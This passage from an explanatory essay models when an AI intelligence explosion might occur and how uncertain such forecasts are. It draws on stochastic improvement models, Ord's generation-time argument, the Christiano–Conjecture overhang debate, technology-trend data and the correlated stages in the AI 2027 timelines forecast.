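The mean date gets later as improvements get larger because a large improvement doesn't speed up research until it arrives, just as interest compounds more slowly when a bank pays it once a year instead of every day. Chan and colleagues' values give 17 months for a tenfold speed-up, but Li and colleagues point out that this is only a mean. The actual time also depends on luck. Its standard deviation is 6.9 months if each doubling is a single improvement, but would be about 0.7 months with 1% improvements.

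The months in the table also depend on what we hold equal between the versions. If we give each version the same expected percentage gain in capability per month, instead of the same expected growth in the logarithm of capability, tenfold jumps have to be much rarer. The mean date of an explosion in the version with tenfold jumps then moves from 25 months to 99, and the chance of one within a year drops from 20% to 0.3%. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is still 65%, because it depends only on $q$. Large improvements therefore widen the relative spread under either assumption, but whether they make a very early explosion more likely depends on which assumption we use.

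It is hard to tell which row is closest to reality because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, $h$ has no direct counterpart in the data. The NanoGPT speedrun gives one rough indication. Its records average a gain of 4.6% per step, and equal improvements of that size would give a relative spread of about 9%. But contestants have good reason to submit small gains, and a contest with a fixed task may miss the rare discoveries that change what AI can do.

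Large model releases don't settle the question either, because the spread depends on how much capability comes from each randomly timed discovery, which can't be inferred from the size of a release. If a release doubles capability by combining 15 small improvements, and the next search speeds up only after the release, the luck in the 15 waits largely averages out. The relative spread is again about 9%, compared with 37% if the whole doubling depended on one discovery.

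Real improvements also differ from each other in size, which adds a second kind of luck. Let $Y$ be the random factor by which one improvement shortens all later waits. After the first improvement, the developer faces the same problem again on a shorter timescale, so

$$T = w\,e_0 + Y\,T',$$

where $T'$ has the same distribution as $T$ and is independent of $e_0$ and $Y$. Li and colleagues derive from this that the squared coefficient of variation is

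$$\frac{2(1-E[Y])}{1-E[Y^2]} - 1.$$

The mean date is $w/(1-E[Y])$, so the mean date and the first expected wait, $w$, determine $E[Y]$. Only $E[Y^2]$ can still vary, and it is smallest when $Y$ is always the same. For a given mean, the date is therefore most predictable when all improvements are the same size.

Variation in the size of improvements can make the date considerably more uncertain. If the log sizes follow an exponential distribution, as they do in Kortum's model of record-breaking ideas, the date has a gamma distribution. When every improvement is a doubling, with a first expected wait of 4.5 months and a mean date of 19 months, the standard deviation of the date is 7.0 months. Switching to exponential log sizes, with the same first expected wait and mean date, raises it to 9.2 months.

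### Forecasting from inside the explosion

As the explosion gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the time remaining.

After one improvement, the remaining time is the same sum as before with $w$ replaced by $qw$. Its mean and standard deviation are both multiplied by $q$, so their ratio doesn't change. With doublings, the expected time left is 19.0 months at the start, with a range of 9.7 to 31.9, and 4.9 months after five doublings, with a range of 2.5 to 8.3. The top of the range is 3.3 times the bottom in both cases.

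Exponential waits are memoryless, so waiting without an improvement doesn't change the expected time left. The forecast date therefore moves one day later for each day without an improvement. When the first doubling arrives, the expected time left falls from 19.0 months to 14.5, which on average offsets the delay.

This relative uncertainty isn't unusually large. If a developer makes improvements at a constant rate and needs 16 more to reach a target, the standard deviation of the remaining time is 25% of its mean. With four to go, it is 50%. Relative uncertainty therefore grows as this developer nears the target, while in the explosion model it stays the same.

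Uncertainty about the date is a practical problem because preparations take a fixed amount of time. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months to put in place. To finish it before the explosion with 95% probability, someone has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their illustration, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it is already too late to have a 95% chance of finishing in time.

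All of this assumes the forecaster knows $h$, $\varepsilon$ and the current rate. A real forecaster would learn something about them from each improvement, so total uncertainty might shrink even though the part due to luck doesn't.

### Going once round the feedback loop

The waits in this model soon become implausibly short. After 19 doublings, when capability is about 500,000 times its starting level, the expected wait falls below a day. After 40 doublings, a trillion-fold improvement, it is four minutes. For comparison, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the theoretical speed limit at about 100 times the recent pace. At that pace, effective training compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power, would double roughly every day.

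In the model, the waits can shrink this far because each improvement speeds up research as soon as it is found. In practice, developers must first build the improvement into an AI system, and that system must start doing research. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. It differs from the gap between improvements, since a company with hundreds of research teams might find something useful every hour and still need three months to train its next AI system.

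Ord numbers the rounds of the loop and writes $T_n$ for the duration of the $n$th round. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains are.

If each round of a loop lasts exactly three months and adds the square of current capability, then capability starting at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after 15 months, 3.3 million. The corresponding smooth equation reaches infinity after three months, when the loop has only reached 2. Capability in the loop also grows very quickly, but it is finite at every date.

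For an infinity at a finite date, Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

1. The durations $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ have a finite sum.
2. Capability grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

An explosion in this sense requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If they last 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite, and even enormous gains in each round can't produce an explosion. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is two months, and adding the same small amount of capability in every round is enough to produce one. Li and colleagues' basic model meets both conditions when $\varepsilon$ is positive, since its expected waits shrink by a constant factor.

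Ord takes his example of a loop that speeds itself up from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about it in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers. The next doubling takes them one year and the one after that six months, so the series ends after four years. The rounds shorten because faster computers speed up every part of the researchers' work, which is no longer true once part of a round, such as building a chip factory, takes a fixed time.

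A forecaster can't tell from falling doubling times whether capability will become infinite at a finite date. If each round lasts three months but multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date.

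How short the loop could become depends on what is being improved. Forethought estimated in 2025 that training a new frontier model takes about three months, while fine-tuning takes much less. Putting new chip technology into production takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Ord notes that an AI could redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, in seconds. He expects such quick changes to stop producing gains soon if the model stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. He concludes that the generation time has a minimum, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement, and suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

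If there is a floor on how short each round can get, and each round multiplies capability by the same factor, progress becomes exponential again. Ord pictures growth at a human pace, then acceleration while the loop gets shorter, then a faster steady exponential and finally a plateau. The faster exponential could still be extremely fast. A trillion-fold improvement would take 40 weeks if capability doubled every week, and ten years if it doubled every three months.

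### What a fixed delay does to the explosion

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the smooth equation. The research workforce depends on the capability that AI had $D$ months ago, since newer improvements aren't in use yet, but the difficulty of finding ideas depends on capability now:

$$\dot{A}(t) = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\left(k\,A(t-D)\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $c$ and $k$ are constants. Writing $B = A^{\beta}$ removes current capability from the right-hand side:

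$$\dot{B}(t) = C\,B(t-D)^{r}, \qquad C = \beta c k^{\lambda}.$$

With a three-month delay, growth over the next three months depends only on the three months just past. Those values are finite, so their sum is finite, and the same argument applies to each later three-month period. So capability never becomes infinite, whatever $D$ and $r$ are. Li and colleagues prove the same for a version with random improvements. During any period of length $D$, the rate can't exceed a limit set by capability at the start of the period, so the number of improvements is finite.

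When $r$ is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by $r$ every $D$ months. With a three-month delay and the central values, the logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a trillion-fold gain becomes a trillion-trillion-fold gain in that time.

Solving the equation month by month shows how much the delay matters before then. Both columns start with capability 1 and the same growth rate.

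| Capability | No delay (months) | Three-month delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 33 |
| 1 million | 16.6 | 43 |
| 1 trillion | 16.6 | 53 |

Without a delay, capability rises from a thousand times its starting level to a trillion times in about five weeks, so the choice of threshold hardly affects the date. With a three-month delay, the same rise takes 20 months. By the time capability becomes infinite in the smooth equation without a delay, it has risen only about tenfold in the delayed version. The delay therefore leaves no single natural date to predict, and a forecaster has to specify a level of capability.

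A fixed delay also prevents the explosion, which a smaller research effort can't do. In the smooth model, permanently moving half of the AI researchers to other work would make the explosion take 2.6 times as long to arrive, but it would still happen.

The delay result assumes that every improvement has to wait $D$ months before it helps. Li and colleagues warn that it doesn't cover systems in which some gains also feed back immediately, as a better scaffold might. If AI can shorten the delay, Ord's conditions apply, and the infinity returns only if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough. The absence of an infinity isn't much reassurance by itself, because progress could still be very fast. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would fit into each year.

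### Ceilings on capability

Li and colleagues leave physical limits out of their basic model, though they show that an explosion is impossible if the rate of improvement eventually levels off. Hyperbolic curves have a poor record where such limits matter. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues note that this date is now about a month away and that the population is still finite.

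A very high ceiling would barely change the date. Forethought roughly estimates that software could become about $10^{12}$ times as efficient before reaching its limits. In the version with doublings and no delay, capability reaches that level when the model has an average of 17 minutes left to run. The shortest possible generation time would have stopped the acceleration long before then.

Lower ceilings matter much more. Ord lists several reasons why progress might stop early, including limits on training data, silicon chips and what neural networks can do. If software could improve only tenfold after full automation, the pace of progress would peak at no more than about 2.5 times its starting level ($10^{0.39}$), even with $r$ well above 1 and no delay.

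The ceiling also depends on what $A$ measures. If $A$ is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake, it goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, which is possible. METR's time horizon is roughly this type of measure, and Ord points out that it could become infinite while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

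## Does an early advance bring later ones forward?

Well before AI does all the research, forecasters have to judge what a good year implies for later progress. A developer that is ahead of expectations might fall back to where it would have been anyway, keep its lead, or pull further ahead. To tell these cases apart, suppose we have two copies of our developer that are identical until month 18, when we give one of them an extra improvement. We then compare how many improvements each has made, on average, by month 36.

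The developer has to be given the improvement, because one it found itself might also be evidence of a larger pool of improvements or better researchers. We assume for now that the forecaster already knows how the developer's rate behaves.

### What is left of the lead

In the *trend model*, capability follows a path set by time. The level at month 36 is the trend for that month plus some noise, regardless of what happened at month 18, so none of the lead remains and the answer is 0. In the *accumulation model*, capability is the sum of all the advances so far. If advances arrive at a constant rate, both copies make the same number of further improvements on average, so the whole lead remains on average and the answer is 1.

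If the rate follows the count, we have to track the expected lead, $d$. In the momentum model each improvement adds $b$ to the rate, so the lead grows at the rate $bd$. In the pool model the copy that is ahead has fewer ideas left to find, so the lead shrinks at the rate $bd$. With $b = 0.02$ per month, a lead of one improvement becomes, after 18 months,

$$e^{0.36} = 1.43 \text{ with momentum}, \qquad e^{-0.36} = 0.70 \text{ with exhaustion}.$$

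The pool result arises because the twin has a 30% chance of finding the same idea on its own by month 36, in which case the gift makes no difference to the count.

Suppose a forecaster expects 18 improvements by month 36, and at month 18 the developer is three ahead of expectations. The forecast for month 36 should then be 18 under the trend model, 20.1 under exhaustion, 21 under a constant rate and 22.3 under momentum.

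However, a lead measured in improvements can shrink while the lead in time stays the same. In the pool of 35 ideas, the expected rate at month 18 is 0.49 per month, so one extra improvement puts the lucky copy about 2.0 months ahead. By month 36 it leads by only 0.70 improvements, but the rate has fallen to 0.34, so the lead is still worth 2.0 months. The lucky copy follows the same expected path as its twin, two months early. The same is true under momentum.

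The developer loses time it had gained only if some other process depends on calendar time. In the pool that gains 0.5 new ideas per month from outside, the long-run rate stays at 0.5 improvements per month however quickly researchers work. The lead again shrinks to 0.70 improvements, but in this case that equals only 1.4 months, and the lead eventually disappears.

| Model | Lead at month 36 (improvements) | Lead at month 18 (months) | Lead at month 36 (months) |
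|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Pool of 35 ideas | 0.70 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pool refilled from outside | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Constant rate | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Momentum | 1.43 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

### Faster now, slower later?

People worried about AI's dangers have debated whether speeding up AI today brings those dangers closer by the same amount. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He argued that holding such methods back creates an *overhang*, in which people underestimate AI for longer, so progress is slower now but faster and more abrupt once they notice.

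The AI safety company Conjecture disagreed. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that small early gains compound into large later ones. Christiano answered in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that "faster AI progress now tends to lead to slower AI progress later". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI depends on investment, computing power, trained people and products as well as on research ideas.
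2. An early advance speeds up these other processes, but by less than its own lead, because they take time.
3. If nobody finds an easy idea now, people will find it quickly later, when the field is larger.
4. An early advance therefore brings powerful AI forward by less time than it was early.

Christiano suggests, as a plausible figure, that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI half a year closer. He also guesses that if someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010, the field would have reached its early 2023 level in about 2018, so the ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years.

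Conjecture argues that a striking advance makes AI more useful to customers and more impressive to outsiders, who then invest earlier than they otherwise would. It also doubts that others would soon have found the same ideas. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture says a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of the technique for a few years before it spread. Christiano thinks it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay therefore had almost no effect.

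The claim about compounding conflicts with the table's point about time. If capability grows exponentially, a sudden doubling makes it twice as high at every later date but brings each later milestone forward by only one doubling time. Commenters pointed out that the "small" early gain on Conjecture's graph was about a full doubling. Conjecture replied with the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion, which grows by 20% a year to $12.4 billion after ten years. But if the whole field invests $100 billion and that also grows by 20% a year, the discovery puts the field 2%, or about 40 days, ahead both at the start and ten years later.

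A lead measured in time can't easily grow. Suppose an advance makes AI as good today as it would have been in a year. By then, the field would also have had more chips, staff and money. If having more of one of these never slows the growth of the others, today's field with the advance can't overtake the field that would have existed a year later, so the lead can't exceed a year. Conjecture's argument therefore works only if investors respond to the surprise itself, or if the advance pushes the field onto a path it wouldn't otherwise have taken. Conjecture does argue that the field took such a path, saying that the focus on ever larger language models was a historical accident that GPT-2 and GPT-3 set in motion.

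How much of a lead survives depends largely on how strongly research effort responds to success. We can apply the idea production function from earlier, with $\beta = 1.01$ and $\lambda = 1.40$, to software whose quality doubles every eight months. If effort follows a schedule set by time, a small early gain in log quality fades at $\beta$ times the growth rate, leaving 21% of it after 18 months. If each 1% gain in quality also raises effort by $\varphi$%, the gain fades at $\beta - \lambda\varphi$ times the growth rate instead. Half of it is then left after 18 months if $\varphi$ is 0.4, and all of it if $\varphi$ is 0.72.

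Guesses about how much ChatGPT sped up later progress vary widely. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic credits ChatGPT with roughly $10 billion of extra investment and guesses that it brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano guesses 1 to 4 weeks, partly because people would probably have noticed AI's progress when GPT-4 came out anyway. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he is right about that, ChatGPT made people notice 15 weeks earlier. His estimate then implies that 7% to 27% of that lead carried over to the arrival of powerful AI, while the critic's implies that between half and all of it did. Neither measured how investors responded.

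### Jumps and pauses in other technologies

A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, replied to Christiano in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. The researcher's best guess was that Christiano was right, but some unpublished work gave reason for caution. It compared two models:

- **Trend:** the quality of a new system comes from a normal distribution centred on an exponential path, so today's result says nothing about the distant future except by improving the estimate of the path.
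- **Accumulation:** advances of random size arrive at random times, so a large advance brings every later level closer.

The researcher thought that drawing advances from a pool without putting them back was probably closer to reality, but the team didn't test this because progress in its data wasn't slowing.

The result is hard to interpret. The researcher writes that the team "did not find evidence that the fractional size of advance was independent" of the time since the last advance or since the start of the trend. Taken literally, this is consistent with the trend model, in which a long wait tends to end in a large jump because the trend has kept rising. But the next sentence says that a large advance seems to have "no effect on the (fractional) rate of progress at later times". That fits accumulation, since the trend model predicts slow progress after a large jump until the trend catches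 up. The researcher probably meant to describe accumulation, because the comment offers the result as a reason to doubt Christiano.

It is weak evidence in either case. The researcher calls the work super preliminary, with a small and probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics. A small dataset could easily miss a real effect. Most of the trends were also roughly exponential.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) contains published data on 38 trends, 20 of which had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier pace. Growth was sometimes much faster afterwards. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.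 Grace (2020) says that a jump is often just the start of a change in the growth rate.

A new kind of material or machine can cause both the jump and the faster growth that follows, so this pattern isn't necessarily momentum. AI Impacts also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Its two AI series, chess programs and image recognition, had no jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, so they provide no evidence about what happens after a jump that large.

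The trend model also implies that if a war or a ban stops progress for five years, the field should return to its old path afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs that found no good example of such a recovery. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

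The earlier investigation describes the same episode as an increase in the rate of progress from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. A return to trend and the start of momentum can look the same on a graph.

The lack of recoveries counts against the trend model, but a pause isn't the exact reverse of an early advance. AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift bans completely, and that investors and skilled people leave while a ban is in force. These losses could keep a field from catching up after a pause, even if the lead from an early advance would have faded.

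### How quickly forecast errors grow

Whether leads last also determines how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast. Write $h(u)$ for what is left of a one-improvement lead after $u$ months, and $\bar\lambda(s)$ for the expected rate at time $s$. Luck during a short period $ds$ adds $\bar\lambda(s)\,ds$ to the variance of the count, and by time $t$ each unit of that luck has shrunk or grown to $h(t-s)$. For the rates used here, which are straight-line functions of the count, adding up all the periods gives

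$$\mathrm{Var}(N(t)) = \int_0^t \bar\lambda(s)\,h(t-s)^2\,ds.$$

With a constant rate, $h$ is always 1, so the variance grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. If the developer steers towards a rising target, as in Cox and Isham's process, $h$ falls towards zero and the variance levels off. The formula also gives the earlier results for momentum and for the pool.

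If 20% improvements arrive at a constant rate for our developer, one standard deviation of capability is a factor of 1.56 after one year, 2.4 after four and 3.8 after nine. If capability instead varied around a fixed, known trend with the same spread after one year, the factor would still be 1.56 after nine years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested which pattern fits real technologies. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each past year, using only the data available by then, they estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes and extended it from the latest cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

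They describe the logarithm of cost, $y_t$, by

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $v_t$ is the surprise in year $t$. A surprise changes the cost by $v_t$ that year and by a further $\theta v_t$ the next, so its lasting effect is $1+\theta$ times its first effect. This is our thought experiment with surprises in place of improvements. If $\theta = -1$, the effect disappears after a year, as in the trend model. If $\theta = 0$, it stays the same size, and if $\theta$ is positive, it grows.

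The table uses their formula for the mean squared forecast error, in units of the variance of the yearly changes and assuming this variance is known.

| Years ahead | $\theta = -1$ (trend) | $\theta = 0$ (accumulation) | $\theta = 0.63$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 21 | 100 | 171 |

Errors grow even in the trend column because the forecaster must estimate the slope from so few years. The actual squared errors were about twice those expected for $\theta = 0$, and $\theta = 0.63$ matched them well for forecasts from one to twenty years ahead. A fixed trend would have given far smaller errors at long range. A trend whose slope kept changing could also produce large errors, but the forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 years of data, roughly as expected if the slopes were stable. The evidence therefore favours accumulation for most of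 these technologies.

The evidence for momentum is weaker. If $\theta$ is 0.63, an unexpected 10% fall in cost tends to bring roughly another 6% the next year. But Farmer and Lafond chose this value to match the size of the errors, and direct estimates from the individual series average only 0.27. They note that many of the costs are yearly averages, and that averaging can create correlation by itself. Averaging a pure random walk over a year gives a $\theta$ of about 0.27, so the direct estimates could come from accumulation without momentum.

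The average of 0.27 also leaves out eight series with estimates of exactly 1 or −1, which Farmer and Lafond treat as probable outliers. Five of these were −1, the value for the trend model. Most of the series are too short to reveal much about any single technology. The estimates for computer hardware, the closest in the collection to AI, include 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for memory chips and −0.15 for hard disks. Across the full collection, costs tended to fall somewhat less than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, which is a slight hint of exhaustion, though few series are long enough to test this.

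None of the 66 series measures the capability of an AI system, and costs can also change because of wages or raw materials. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts from Wright's law, which ties cost to total production so far. If Wright's law is right, an early burst of production brings later cost cuts forward. But the two kinds of forecast were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their errors do little to show whether costs depend on time or on past production.

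## Shared causes and shared ignorance

Forecasters can't take two identical AI companies, give one an extra improvement and compare the results, so they compare developers that had early successes with developers that didn't. If the early leaders go on to do better, the cause could be momentum, but they might also have had more chips, money or good researchers all along.

### True and apparent contagion

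Statisticians first met this problem in records of accidents. In 1920, Major Greenwood and Udny Yule studied women who worked in British munitions factories during the First World War. Some had several accidents and many had none, and the differences were larger than luck would produce if everyone faced the same risk. One accident may have made the next more likely, for instance by making a worker nervous, or some workers may have been more accident-prone from the start. William Feller pointed out in 1943 that both explanations can give the same distribution of counts, the negative binomial. The first explanation is now called true contagion and the second apparent contagion.

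The same thing happens with improvements. In the earlier momentum model, with rate $a + bn$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.02$, the count after 36 months is negative binomial, with a mean of 18 and a dispersion of 2.05. The count would have exactly the same distribution if there were no momentum and each developer worked at its own constant rate, with the rates following a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12. In that case, 90% of developers would have rates between 0.32 and 0.71.

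The dates of the improvements would still distinguish these two models. By month 18, the average developer has made 9 improvements if rates are constant, but only 7.4 with momentum.

That clue disappears if inputs grow. Suppose every developer's rate rises by 2% a month because chips get cheaper on a fixed schedule, and each developer also has a constant multiplier $W$ for its funding and talent:

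$$\lambda(t) = W\,b\,e^{bt}.$$

Improvements have no effect on $W$ or on the price of chips, so this model has no momentum. Let $W$ vary between developers according to a gamma distribution with shape $r = a/b$ and scale 1 (here $r$ isn't the returns to research). An outsider doesn't know a developer's $W$ and has to estimate it from the $n$ improvements made by date $t$. Bayes' rule gives an average of $(r+n)e^{-bt}$, so the rate given the record is

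$$(r+n)\,e^{-bt}\cdot b\,e^{bt} = a + bn.$$

This model gives the same rate as the momentum model after every possible history, so the two assign the same probability to every possible record, including the dates. An analyst with one record from each of a thousand developers couldn't tell the two models apart.

Both models give the same forecast from the record, but they differ in the effect they predict for an action. Giving a developer an extra improvement speeds up its later ones under momentum, but not if the apparent momentum comes from funding and talent.

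### Inputs, shocks and replays

Measuring the inputs is one way to separate the explanations. Suppose a developer needs two months to find an improvement with 1,000 chips, and one month to find the next with 2,000. Both gaps last 2,000 chip-months. If the rate of improvements is proportional to the number of chips and nothing else changes it, gaps measured in chip-months are independent and have the same exponential distribution. Gaps that still get shorter in chip-months would suggest momentum or another shared cause.

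This method can go wrong in two ways. First, doubling the chips may less than double the rate of improvements. If the rate rises only 1.4-fold, the second gap averages about 2,800 chip-months, which looks like exhaustion even though ideas are no harder to find. Second, if the last improvement persuaded investors to pay for the new chips, measuring gaps in chip-months removes a real part of momentum. The adjusted gaps then show only whether an improvement speeds up research with the same inputs.

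A sudden change from outside avoids the second problem. Suppose a delayed shipment of chips stops a developer's research for six months, and it makes three fewer improvements as a result. If chips were the only reason for its earlier acceleration, its rate returns to normal when they arrive. In the momentum model, the three missing improvements lower the rate by 0.06 per month even after research resumes. The developer then makes roughly two or three fewer improvements over the next three years, which is less than the normal variation in a single record. An analyst would therefore need many such interruptions, all unrelated to how the research was going. A loss of funding, for example, may happen because the company has run out of good ideas.

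The most direct test would be to run the same history many times. Under apparent contagion, a developer that does well in one run tends to do well in the others, because it has the same funding and talent each time. Under true contagion, doing well in one run doesn't make it more likely to do well in another, because its luck differs each time. We can't rerun a company, but someone could run many copies of an AI agent on the NanoGPT speedrun, all starting from the same record with the same chips, and give half of them an extra improvement. This could measure momentum within the contest, but not the effects of money and staff, which may matter most for a company.

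### Many groups in one record

Pooling the work of many research groups can create the opposite illusion, in which a very regular process looks random.

Suppose a field has 20 independent groups, and each makes an improvement exactly every 40 months, starting at a random time. The field as a whole then averages one improvement every two months. After one group's improvement, the chance that none of the other 19 makes one within $s$ months is

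$$\left(1 - \frac{s}{40}\right)^{19},$$

which is close to $e^{-0.5s}$. About 62% of the gaps in the pooled record last longer than a month and 14% longer than four months, compared with 61% and 14% for a Poisson process. A histogram of these gaps would suggest that improvements arrive at random, although no single group's gaps vary at all.

The Palm–Khintchine theorem generalizes this. If many independent groups each contribute a small share of the improvements, the pooled record approaches a Poisson process, whatever the pattern within each group. But the approximation holds only over periods short compared with each group's own gaps. Over three years, each of the 20 groups makes one improvement with probability 0.9 and otherwise none. The total has a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 4.2 for a Poisson process with the same mean. Someone who inferred a Poisson process from the gaps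 would therefore make the three-year forecast about three times too wide.

This happens because pooling independent groups of the same kind doesn't change the dispersion over a given period. The variance and the mean of the total grow in the same proportion, so the field's dispersion over three years is 0.1, the same as each group's.

A shared cause breaks this rule. Suppose each group makes improvements in a Poisson process, but the price of chips multiplies all their rates by the same random factor, with a standard deviation of 24%. Over three years, one group's dispersion is 1.05, which an analyst could hardly distinguish from 1. The field's dispersion is 2.05, because the groups' separate luck averages out but the effect of the chip price doesn't. AI companies buy many of their chips from the same suppliers and read many of the same papers, so records of individual groups may be a poor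 guide to how uncertain the field's progress is.

### Not knowing the overall pace

Gaps can also be correlated only in a forecaster's beliefs, because the forecaster doesn't know the rate. Suppose one developer has a constant rate and independent gaps, and a forecaster believes that the rate follows the gamma distribution above, with a 90% range from 0.32 to 0.71 per month. A long first gap is evidence that the rate is low, so the forecaster should expect later gaps to be longer too.

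In this example the correlation between any two gaps is $1/r$, or about 0.06. That looks negligible, but it is the same for the first and the eighteenth gap as for neighbouring ones. To see its effect, take $n$ stages whose lengths each have standard deviation $s$, with a correlation of $c$ between every pair. The earlier formula for the variance of a sum of gaps then becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = ns^2\left[1 + (n-1)c\right].$$

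With 18 gaps, a correlation of 0.06 doubles the variance. But the developer's record would not reveal the correlation, because the true rate is constant within that record.

Forecasts often have only a few stages, but each stage is very uncertain. The table gives the standard deviation of the total when each stage has a standard deviation of one year.

| Stages | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.2$ | $c = 0.7$ | $c = 1$ |
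|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 years | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 4.9 years | 11.6 | 20.3 | 24.0 |

A forecast that treats its stages as independent looks more precise as it adds stages. If each stage averages two years, the standard deviation falls from 20% of the expected total time with six stages to 10% with 24. If the correlation between stages is 0.7, the standard deviation barely changes, from 43% to 42%. A forecaster therefore can't remove doubt about the overall pace by dividing the path into smaller steps.

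This kind of uncertainty, unlike luck, shrinks as stages are completed. Suppose the logarithms of the stage lengths have normal distributions with equal variances and a correlation of 0.7, so that 70% of the variance comes from the common pace. If the first stage takes twice its median time, the forecaster should multiply the medians of the other stages by $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6. After three stages, the forecaster knows much more about the pace, and the correlation between the remaining stages falls from 0.7 to 0.23.

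### The gaps in AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, built this kind of correlation into its forecasts. It estimated when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts when AI roughly matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds up seven further gaps.

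The length of one gap comes from a separate simulation of how quickly AI learns to do longer tasks. The method draws the lengths of the other six from lognormal distributions, so the logarithm of each length follows a bell curve. These six lengths are positively correlated because Lifland and Jurkovic argue that the difficulties of reaching the different capabilities are likely correlated.

Their own estimates support this. The table shows the median lengths of the six gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and estimates from two professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

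| What AI still has to learn | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback from tests | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Working cheaply and fast enough | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch has the longest estimate in every row, and Jurkovic never has a longer one than Lifland. If opinions about the different gaps were unrelated, the order would probably change from row to row. But the agreement is less striking than it looks, because the forecasters used some of the same data and reasoning. The order changes for the seventh gap, about longer tasks, where FutureSearch has the shortest estimate.

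We can use Lifland's six medians, which add up to 24.5 months, to work out how much the correlation matters. If the gaps were independent, the chance that all six were shorter than their medians would be only 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.7 between their logarithms, it would be 22%. The chance that all six are longer rises by the same amount.

Correlation also brings the median date forward. Lifland's distributions have long upper tails. For example, his 80% range for working without feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months. If the six gaps are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one falls in the longest fifth of its distribution, and one very long gap is enough to delay the total. The median total is then roughly 44 months. If the gaps are perfectly correlated, they are all long or all short, and the median is 24.5 months. The mean is 68 months in both cases. A forecaster who wrongly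 assumed independence would therefore put the median too late and underestimate the chance of a very early date.

The size of the correlation is a matter of judgement, and some of it may be negative. The FutureSearch forecasters note that good planning skills would help AI work without feedback. If AI reached the earlier milestones without these skills, the lack of them could become the main bottleneck. A short early gap would then be followed by a longer one, because AI would still need to develop the planning skills it had skipped.

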